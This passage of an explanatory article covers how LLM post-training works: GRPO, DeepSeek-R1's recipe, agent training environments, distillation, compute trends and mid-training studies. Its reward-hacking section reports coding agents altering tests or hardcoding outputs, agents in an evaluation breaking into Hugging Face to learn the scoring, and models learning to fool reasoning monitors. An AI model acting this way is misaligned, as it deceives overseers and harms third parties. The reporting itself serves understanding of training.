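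$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Suppose the model answers a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for the six wrong ones. A correct answer's advantage is larger when fewer answers are correct, and would be about +2.65 if only one of the eight were.

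The trainer maximizes the following objective:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

Here yᵢ is a rollout, |yᵢ| is its length in tokens, and ρ is the probability of token t under the weights in training, divided by its probability when the generator produced it. The clip function limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer stops improving the objective once that probability has risen by 20%, for example from 0.10 to 0.12. Some versions also subtract the KL penalty used in RLHF.

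If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero and the group teaches the model nothing. When the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

At p = 0.5, over 99% of groups of eight are useful. At p = 0.01, only about 8% of groups of eight are useful, compared with 47% of groups of 64. Chen and colleagues report that groups usually contain 8 or 16 rollouts, but they use 64 for tasks such as writing low-level code for graphics chips.

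Choosing problems of the wrong difficulty can waste a lot of computation. During training on software tasks, the open model GLM-5 solved 55% of the problems on all 16 attempts, so more than half of the generated work had no effect on the weights, and the average reward stayed flat. A run with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the opposite problem. After the first training step, the number of groups of attempts without a single solution jumped, and performance recovered only slowly. Developers try to keep the success rate in a middle range, which means finding harder tasks as the model improves.

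### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made this loop the main part of training R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. It first applied GRPO directly to a base model, without SFT, to produce R1-Zero. This approach relies on the base model solving some problems by chance, since GRPO has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds. Models trained this way typically begin to write long chains of reasoning, because attempts with longer reasoning succeed more often.

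DeepSeek used R1-Zero mainly to prepare the full four-stage run. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough, because checking the final answer does not reward reasoning that a person can follow or good replies to requests with no single right answer.

The first stage, called a "cold start," was a round of SFT on reasoning examples. DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero and used them to filter prompts and build these examples. The second stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, therefore started with a model that could already set out its reasoning. This stage used RLVR on a much larger scale than earlier recipes did.

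The third stage was rejection-sampled SFT. The developer has the model answer each prompt many times, discards the answers that fail a check, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. If two answers out of eight are correct, it is fine-tuned on those two. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't train the model to avoid the six failures, but it produces a fixed dataset that developers can inspect, clean and combine with other material. DeepSeek mixed reasoning examples with non-reasoning ones. The fourth stage was a final, broader run of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output.

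SFT played a different role here than in InstructGPT. It prepared the model for reinforcement learning and then tidied up the results, while reinforcement learning produced most of the gain. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that about 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) notes that o1 improved most in areas where a program can check the answer.

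### From single answers to long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions before there is anything to check, whereas a math problem needs only one answer. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's measurements of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. A turn is one response from the model, usually followed by the result of a tool call.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
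| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A competitive programming rollout takes 34 minutes in a single turn, so lengthy reasoning can slow a rollout almost as much as tools do. These wall-clock times depend partly on Microsoft's hardware, but the differences between tasks are large. The same system could finish more than 40 instruction-following rollouts, one after another, in the time a typical software rollout takes.

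Long tasks also give the model less to learn from. In the basic form of GRPO, all 249 turns share one advantage, so if the agent wastes an hour on a wrong idea before fixing the bug, training reinforces that hour too. Some developers use process reward models, which score individual turns.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) argues that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Pre-training compares the model's prediction with the real text at every token. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail grade provides at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a thousand tokens or a million. This explains well why reinforcement learning takes so much compute, but bits are a poor measure of usefulness. Most of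 the information in a web page concerns wording and incidental facts, while a failed test bears directly on whether the model can do the job.

Kourabi and Patel describe an automated method for building training tasks, used for SWE-rebench, a collection of Python problems. It starts with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 public projects and keeps those that solved a well-described problem and added or changed tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. The software then runs the tests before and after the human programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, all the failing tests must pass after it, and no test that passed before may break. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests.

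SWE-smith gets more tasks from each project by adding bugs to working code. It creates the bugs by prompting a language model for a subtle error, flipping the branches of an if-statement or reversing an old fix, and it keeps any that break an existing test. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, about as many as SWE-rebench has.

Web tasks require working copies of websites. Contractors build imitations of sites such as DoorDash, often for about $20,000 each, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Developers can combine several imitations into one task. For example, an agent may be halfway through a programming job when a message arrives in a copy of Slack, the workplace chat program, asking for a different feature.

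If the trainer waits for a whole batch of rollouts to finish, a few long ones can leave hundreds of GPUs idle, as Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* explains. Waiting would waste a lot of computing time at the scale the Chinese company MiniMax used to train its M2.5 model, with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens, more than 100,000 different agent programs and environments, and millions of samples a day.

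Most developers of open training software therefore let generation and training run at the same time. In PipelineRL, the trainer sends new weights to the generator while rollouts are still in progress, so one version of the model may start a rollout and a later version finish it. Training can still work with some of this mismatch, or staleness, but too much makes learning worse, so developers discard samples that are too many updates old.

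Some software for training agents saves an unfinished rollout and resumes it in a later batch, after the model has been updated. The updated model may start with files that an earlier version left half-edited, and it is then rewarded or penalized for decisions it didn't make. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low success rate in one of their runs, but they didn't test the explanation.

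### Grading work without a checkable answer

A program can't decide whether a legal memo is persuasive or a slide deck suits its audience, so for this kind of work developers hire specialists through companies such as Surge and Mercor. Lawyers, doctors and finance professionals design tasks, write reference solutions and often write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of rollouts.

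For a tax return, a rubric might give four points for the correct taxable income, three for the right deductions, two for the right forms and one for a clear note to the client. A return with only the right income and a clear note would get five points out of ten, or a reward of 0.5. Partial credit helps GRPO on hard tasks because a group with no fully successful attempts can still contain better and worse ones.

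People still write most rubrics, though some companies are trying to have models write them. Grading with a language model takes longer than running a test, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, just as it can with a reward model.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. A coding agent might change the tests, or write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. GRPO quickly makes such a trick more common. If seven genuine attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth passes the checker by cheating, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real solution would have received.

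Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose, which was a mild case of this problem. Adding graded chat prompts helped because this second reward covered what the constraint checks had left out. The problem showed up on AlpacaEval, which the constraint training didn't target.

Agents with access to a computer can look for weaknesses well beyond the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported the next month that about 700 agents joined the attack and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in happened during a test, so it doesn't show that training rewarded this exact behaviour. But an agent that learned the scoring rules during training could use them to earn rewards.

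Developers also monitor agents' written reasoning, which can reveal exploits that a test would miss. But if they make the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model can learn to fool the monitor, as it can other graders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitored, according to Lambert.

### Specialist teachers and a single student

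Even with good rewards, training one model on mathematics, programming and long agent tasks together eventually improves some abilities while weakening others. Every team also has to share one expensive run. Many developers now train a separate specialist model for each area and then combine them.

DeepSeek moved to this approach gradually. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their answers, and finished with a mixed round of GRPO. The Chinese company Xiaomi changed the second step in MiMo-V2-Flash. Interconnects dates that model to January 2026 and credits it with introducing multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi first gave the model general SFT, then trained about six specialist teachers using the older methods. Finally, one student attempted tasks from every area, and the relevant teacher supplied target probabilities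 for each token the student wrote.

The student minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, which for multiple teachers can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{k(x)}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the student's own attempt, k(x) is the teacher for that kind of prompt, and v runs over every token that could come next. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss at that position is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The loss is zero when both models assign the same probabilities.

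On-policy distillation differs from SFT on a teacher's answers mainly because the student learns from its own text. An SFT example shows how to continue after the teacher's correct third line of a solution. But if the student drops a minus sign in its own third line, the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line can show it how to recover. The student also gets feedback at every token, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 comparisons with the teacher, where ordinary RLVR would provide one reward.

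Reverse KL divergence penalizes the student most for generating text to which the teacher assigns very low probability. When the teacher has two good ways to solve a problem, the student can learn one well without learning the other. This suits the goal of a reliable model, though it may reduce the variety of the model's answers.

DeepSeek used more than ten teachers in this way for V4 in April 2026. NVIDIA did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra but ran the process twice, improving the teachers between rounds. The second round makes sense because distillation stops improving a student once it matches its teachers perfectly, so new ability has to come mostly from the teachers' own reinforcement learning. Lambert also lists the latest GPT models among those trained this way.

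Other developers get good results without it. Microsoft AI trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, covering science and mathematics, agentic coding, and helpfulness and safety. It combined them through SFT on their reasoning traces and then a final run of reinforcement learning. The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro. Kimi K2.5 was trained on several kinds of task in one joint run, while GLM-5 learned reasoning, agent work and general skills in turn, with some distillation between stages. These models have different bases and training data, so comparing their scores doesn't show which way of combining skills is best. Specialist teachers may owe their popularity as much to the ease of dividing work between teams as to better results.

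The teachers in the 2026 recipes are the developer's own models, usually trained from the same SFT model as the student. "Distillation" can also mean training on the output of another company's model, and Timbers suspects that Chinese laboratories do both.

### How the use of computing has changed

SemiAnalysis's outside estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI has pre-training falling from 67% to 7% of the companies' computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. These are shares of all their computing, including what they use to answer customers, so the two don't add up to 100%. As a share of these two kinds of training alone, pre-training falls from about 93% to 11%. The 93% is consistent with a separate account from Epoch AI, a research group, that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training computing when the European Union drafted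 its AI Act.

Pre-training can grow even as its share of computing shrinks. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. If combined computing also tripled each year, it grew about 20-fold over the period SemiAnalysis covers. Pre-training would then have about doubled, while post-training would have grown more than 200-fold. These multiples are rough, because a dollar buys more computing each year.

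Much of the new computing goes into generating rollouts, the model's attempts at problems. In the Qwen3 run that began with problems that were too hard, 192 chips generated rollouts and 64 updated the weights. The trainer still spent 30% of its time waiting. To avoid delays from slow rollouts, the system started more than it needed and discarded 60% of them.

The returns also encourage developers to keep spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that performance rises log-linearly with the length of reinforcement learning, and Microsoft AI reports the same pattern over thousands of steps. On such a curve, gains are predictable but require more and more training. If doubling the training adds three points to a score, the next three points require another doubling.

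The two companies are not typical of the industry. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that the Qwen developers were using about 5% as much computing for post-training as for pre-training, and that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was below 5% at its launch. The shares are also a poor guide to how any single model was made. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small part of spending on research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments and other development work.

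This shift makes pre-training a less complete guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pre-training loss, among other measures, to limit the pace of AI development. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that the loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly by the time they are released.

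## How mid-training changes what post-training can achieve

Post-training starts from the weights that mid-training produces, so the same fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can lead to very different models. Liu and colleagues studied this in small models, where they could control every phase of training.

### Mid-training as a bridge

The researchers pre-trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on 128 billion tokens each. All of them began on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. Partway through, the researchers started to mix in one kind of specialized data, while a control model stayed on C4 to the end. They then fine-tuned each model on a small dataset and measured its loss on new examples of the task, as well as on held-out C4 text to see how much it had forgotten.

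In their account, mid-training works by "distributional bridging". A model that has read only web pages has to change a lot to write Python, and large changes damage what it already knows. If it has already seen some code, fine-tuning has less left to do. Their bound on forgetting expresses this idea:

$$J_P(\theta_K)-J_P(\theta_0)\;\le\;\underbrace{-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla J_P(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla J_T(\theta_t)}_{\text{alignment}}\;+\;\underbrace{L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{*}\big)}_{\text{effort}}$$

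J_P is the loss on pre-training text, and J_T is the loss on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning starts at the weights θ₀ and takes K steps with learning rate η. The left side is the rise in pre-training loss over those steps.

The alignment term compares the slopes of the two losses. Suppose a model has only two weights, with slopes of 1 and 2 for the web-text loss and 3 and −1 for the Python loss. Multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding the products gives 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The sum is positive, so a small training step on Python lowers both losses. If the Python slopes were −3 and 1, the sum would be −1, and the same kind of step would cause some forgetting of the web text.

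The effort term covers the increase in pre-training loss that the slopes alone don't predict. Loss surfaces curve, so a step can raise the pre-training loss even when the slopes agree. L_P limits how sharply the pre-training loss curves, and J_T* is the lowest loss the task allows. The extra increase from each step is at most proportional to the square of the gradient's length. With a small enough learning rate, each step also lowers the task loss in proportion to that square, so the total extra increase is limited by how far the task loss has to fall, J_T(θ₀) − J_T*. Mid-training on related data lowers J_T(θ₀), and halving the gap halves the effort term.

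The bound assumes plain gradient descent and smooth losses, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that these assumptions hold throughout a real model. It also limits only worst-case forgetting, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that a model forgets less. The argument therefore depends on the experiments. The table shows the task loss of the 1-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning.

| Data mixed into C4 | Python | School math (GSM8K) |
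|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 |
| 12% mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 |
| 5% instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| 20% question-and-answer text | 2.174 | 0.943 |
| 20% higher-quality web pages | 2.175 | 0.943 |

Mid-training on code lowered the Python loss by 0.286, raising the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token from about 11% to 15%. The unrelated mixtures didn't lower it. On the other two fine-tuning sets, LIMA's general instructions and a set of science questions, no mixture helped much, perhaps because web pages already resemble them.

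Models also tended to forget less when the mid-training data matched the fine-tuning task. After fine-tuning on school math, the model whose mid-training included mathematics had a C4 loss of 3.018, compared with 3.134 for the control. After fine-tuning on Python, the largest model had almost the same C4 loss with or without the code mixture, but the mixture lowered the 410-million-parameter model's loss from 5.032 to 4.608.

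Liu and colleagues also scored how similar each mixture was to each fine-tuning set, using only how often each token appears. The score's correlation with the gains was 0.87 in the smallest model and weaker in larger ones. To avoid repeating data, the researchers introduced code after 12.6 billion tokens of training and instructions only after about 84 billion. The model therefore saw about 23 billion tokens of code but just over 2 billion of instructions, so the experiment shows little about what more instruction data would do.

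### Mixing gradually or switching late

In their two smallest models, Liu and colleagues also compared the 20% code mixture with continued pre-training on code alone. The 160-million-parameter model gave these results after fine-tuning on Python:

| Training before fine-tuning | Python loss | C4 loss |
|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens | 2.134 | 5.079 |
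| 100% code from 83 billion tokens | 2.219 | 5.369 |

Continued pre-training led to less improvement in Python and more forgetting than having no code phase at all, even though the model saw about 45 billion tokens of code, nearly twice as many as with the mixture. The amount of code therefore can't explain the result, but the starting point might.

A separate experiment independently varied when code was introduced and its share of the mixture. When code was introduced early, after about 12 billion tokens, an 80% share gave the lowest Python loss. When it was introduced at 105 billion tokens, an 80% share did much worse than 10%. Raising the share also didn't make up for a late start. A 30% share from 84 billion tokens supplies about 50% more code than a 10% share from 42 billion, yet the model ended with a higher Python loss.

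The researchers suggest that models have a "plasticity window" and adapt less easily later in training. A simpler possible explanation is the learning rate, which their cosine schedule had lowered to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. A low learning rate would explain why late code helps less, but not why a larger share of late code does worse than a small one. That result fits better with the idea that abrupt changes in the data are harmful. The practical lesson is limited because a developer who starts from a finished model can raise the learning rate again, as Olmo 3's developers did.

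### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Fine-tuning can train a model on solutions it would never have written. RLVR trains it only on its own attempts, so researchers disagree about whether RLVR can add reasoning ability or only make existing ability reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Programming problems and questions about images showed the same pattern.

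The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on competition problems and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

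On new problems, the success rate with one attempt rose mostly during the first 150 training steps, while the success rate with 256 attempts fell mostly after that. A shorter run would have kept nearly all of the single-attempt gain.

Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both. Training raises the success rate on the easy problem to 90%, but it favours a style of answer that works badly on the hard problem, where the rate drops to 0.05%. The average pass@1 is now 45%, but 256 attempts at the hard problem succeed only about 12% of the time, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 56%.

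Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model reached some right answers by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so hundreds of guesses might hit it. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain programs that pass a full set of tests.

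On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model could no longer solve four that the base model could, but it solved one that the base model couldn't. Training therefore added some problems to those the model could solve, but removed more. On MATH500, the model trained for 150 steps still led by one point at 256 attempts, although base models had already reached 96% there and had little room to show an advantage.

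By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 by fine-tuning on its reasoning traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. The reasoning traces that developers now include in mid-training also usually come from stronger models, so they may widen the range of problems a model can solve before reinforcement learning begins.

Later work has found the same crossover. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes flatly that the method doesn't expand ability. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop might be a single problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that, without outside exploration, the method mostly reweights solutions the model already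 samples, and that on problems at the limit of the model's ability, it can commit too early to a wrong approach.

The best-known result on the other side is ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), it improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models did poorly. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the two sides may be describing different stages of the same process. Early training favours solutions that already work and may narrow the model's range, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it.

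*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it follows individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, including problems on a benchmark outside the training data. A larger number became unsolvable, which hid these gains in the total. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never add anything. It also suggests that the narrowing comes largely from continued training on problems the model can already solve.

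Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts before further training, one can say that it already had the ability and that training only made success common. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can use them to find a correct attempt, so 256 varied attempts may be more useful than a single good one. Someone asking a medical question has no automatic way to pick out the right answer, so one that the model almost never gives is of little use.

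### Problems at the edge of competence

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what data a commercial base model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems.

A program generated each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story about animals in a zoo, teachers in a school or films at a festival. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. Pre-training used problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if the result and every intermediate step were right, which largely ruled out lucky guesses.

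The base model solved nearly all problems of the familiar length within 128 attempts. It solved some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with up to 10 operations, every version improved pass@1 but none improved pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which appeared in neither pre-training nor this round of reinforcement learning. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations produced almost no improvement, and its reward stayed flat.

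Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". This range reflects GRPO's need for groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but can solve within many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on an ordered sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

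The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on pre-training. When a fifth of the pre-training data came from the harder end of the familiar range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. More hard data in pre-training gave a better final model but left less for reinforcement learning to add. This may explain some of the conflicting results in other studies, because standard math and programming tests cover material that base models have seen many times.

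### A little exposure goes a long way

Another experiment tested whether skill transfers to a new setting. The pre-training data included zoo problems of every length but only the simplest school problems, which had two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal amounts of both, with up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model never learned to solve harder ones. At 1%, it learned to solve those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

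One percent of this dataset is still 100 million tokens, or one for every parameter in the model. One percent also isn't a general threshold. In a related experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pre-training but covered the full range of lengths, and the model improved at them even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. The content of the examples evidently matters as well as their number.

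When the simple school problems made up 1% of pre-training, the results also depended on the reinforcement learning data. Training on zoo problems alone, or with 1% school problems, barely helped in the school setting. Raising the share of school problems in that data to 10% increased pass@128 there by more than 76 points, and going higher added little. Mid-training is a natural place to supply such missing basics, since adding them to pre-training would mean starting again.

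Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. This raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on the longest problems and reduced the number of right answers that came from faulty reasoning. They could check the steps only because the program that made each problem also supplied every step of the solution.

### Dividing a budget between the two phases

If mid-training supplies the basics and reinforcement learning builds on them, a developer has to decide how much computing to give each. Zhang and colleagues convert reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

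$$T_{\mathrm{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each (six here), and L is the length of an attempt, set at 2,048 tokens. Ordinary training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about ten: two to generate the token, two to run a fixed reference model on it, and six to update the weights. The ratio of ten to six gives the factor of 5/3.

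The main comparison doesn't quite follow this formula. It compares 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of reinforcement learning at 1,024 problems per step, which is equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens by the formula. The appendix corrects this by matching the budgets at several sizes, up to 20 billion tokens. In both phases, most problems had 11 to 14 operations.

At every matched budget, giving 20% to reinforcement learning produced the best pass@1 on problems of that length. For the harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, giving it 80% produced the best pass@1. The 80% share also produced the best pass@128 on the harder problems at 4.2 billion tokens, but from 8.4 billion upward, reinforcement learning alone did best. With enough reinforcement learning, the model could apparently learn what mid-training would have taught it.

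These percentages depend on how compute is measured. The formula counts every attempt at its maximum length, which overstates the compute used for short answers. It also treats all operations as equally fast, although generating text one token at a time usually uses hardware much less efficiently than training does. Measuring hours or dollars instead might give a different split.

### Why Llama and Qwen respond differently

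After DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could work directly on a base model, many researchers repeated the result with Qwen models but struggled with Meta's Llama. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model from each family the same training on about 8,000 math problems.

Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose substantially. Llama hardly improved, and its score on GSM8K fell. Its answers soon reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, but it typically gave a final answer first and then repeated itself until it ran out of space. Reasoning that comes after an answer can't improve it, so the training had few good examples to reinforce.

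Wang and colleagues then mid-trained the Llama model on various mixtures of 20 billion tokens before repeating the reinforcement learning. The results depended heavily on the quality of the math text. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a set of mathematical web pages, led to large gains, while FineMath-4plus led to small ones and did not stop the repetition. The two mid-trained models had differed only slightly before reinforcement learning. When the researchers extended mid-training to as many as 100 billion tokens, the added benefit again often appeared only after reinforcement learning. Testing a mid-trained model before reinforcement learning can therefore miss much of the benefit of mid-training.

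Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions helped only once the researchers also added 1% general instructions. Long solutions, which include checking and backtracking, helped more but made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden jumps in response length and drops in score. The instructions didn't fix this, so the researchers had to change the prompt and gradually raise the length limit during training.

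The full recipe used 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then 20 billion with a falling rate and more worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, the resulting models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size on math, so Llama's design doesn't prevent it from learning this way. Qwen's head start may come from similar data, but this is hard to confirm because its developers haven't published the data. A much larger Llama model rewrote the web pages for the 200-billion-token stage, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge.

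### What each phase does to the weights

PRISM, IBM's study of mid-training on math, code and science, tests the same idea on more model families. Runwal and colleagues followed three models with about 8 billion parameters through the whole sequence, using 200 problems from MATH500 and eight answers to each:

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
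| Llama-3.1 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

The score of Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA model, fell after mid-training and then rose with reinforcement learning. The base model already solved two thirds of the problems with short, direct answers, typically about 450 tokens long. Mid-training quadrupled that length, and the researchers suggest that long reasoning interfered with the model's earlier tendency to answer directly until reinforcement learning rewarded whatever worked. But the drop may be due as much to how the model was tested. In the study's main evaluation, which used different settings, mid-training raised the same model's MATH500 score from 49.5 to 76.6. Llama scored 73.5 after mid-training in that evaluation, compared with 43.1 in this table.

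When Runwal and colleagues skipped mid-training and applied reinforcement learning directly to Granite's base model, it scored about 37 points lower in math and 14 lower in code than when they mid-trained it first. On AIME, the base versions of Granite, Llama and Mistral stayed close to zero throughout, and only Nemotron-H improved somewhat.

This comparison disadvantages the base models more than it appears to, because the researchers picked the math problems by testing the mid-trained Granite model and keeping those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. These problems were barely within that model's ability and probably well beyond the base model's. If a base model solves such a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success to learn from. Easier problems might have narrowed the gap, though a base model that scores 17% on MATH500 would still need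 to improve much more to reach the same level.

The results for science, on GPQA-Diamond, avoid this difficulty, because they compare two mid-trained versions of Granite:

| Mid-training data | Reinforcement learning data | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Math and code | Math and code | 35.5 |
| Math and code | Math, code and science | 35.7 |
| Math, code and science | Math and code | 52.9 |
| Math, code and science | Math, code and science | 51.5 |

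Science data in mid-training added about 17 points, while science problems in reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Before reinforcement learning, the better of the two models had scored only 29.1, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Mid-training had evidently improved it in a way that didn't show up in this score, much as in the Llama experiments. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which inflates them all slightly, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

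The two phases also changed the weights very differently. Runwal and colleagues measured the distance between the old and new weights relative to the size of the old ones:

$$\delta(W)=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

For Granite, this was 0.175 in mid-training and 0.0003 in reinforcement learning, about 580 times smaller. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights by at least 1%, compared with about 5% of the weights in reinforcement learning. Most of the weight change in reinforcement learning happened in the first 200 to 400 steps of a 960-step run.

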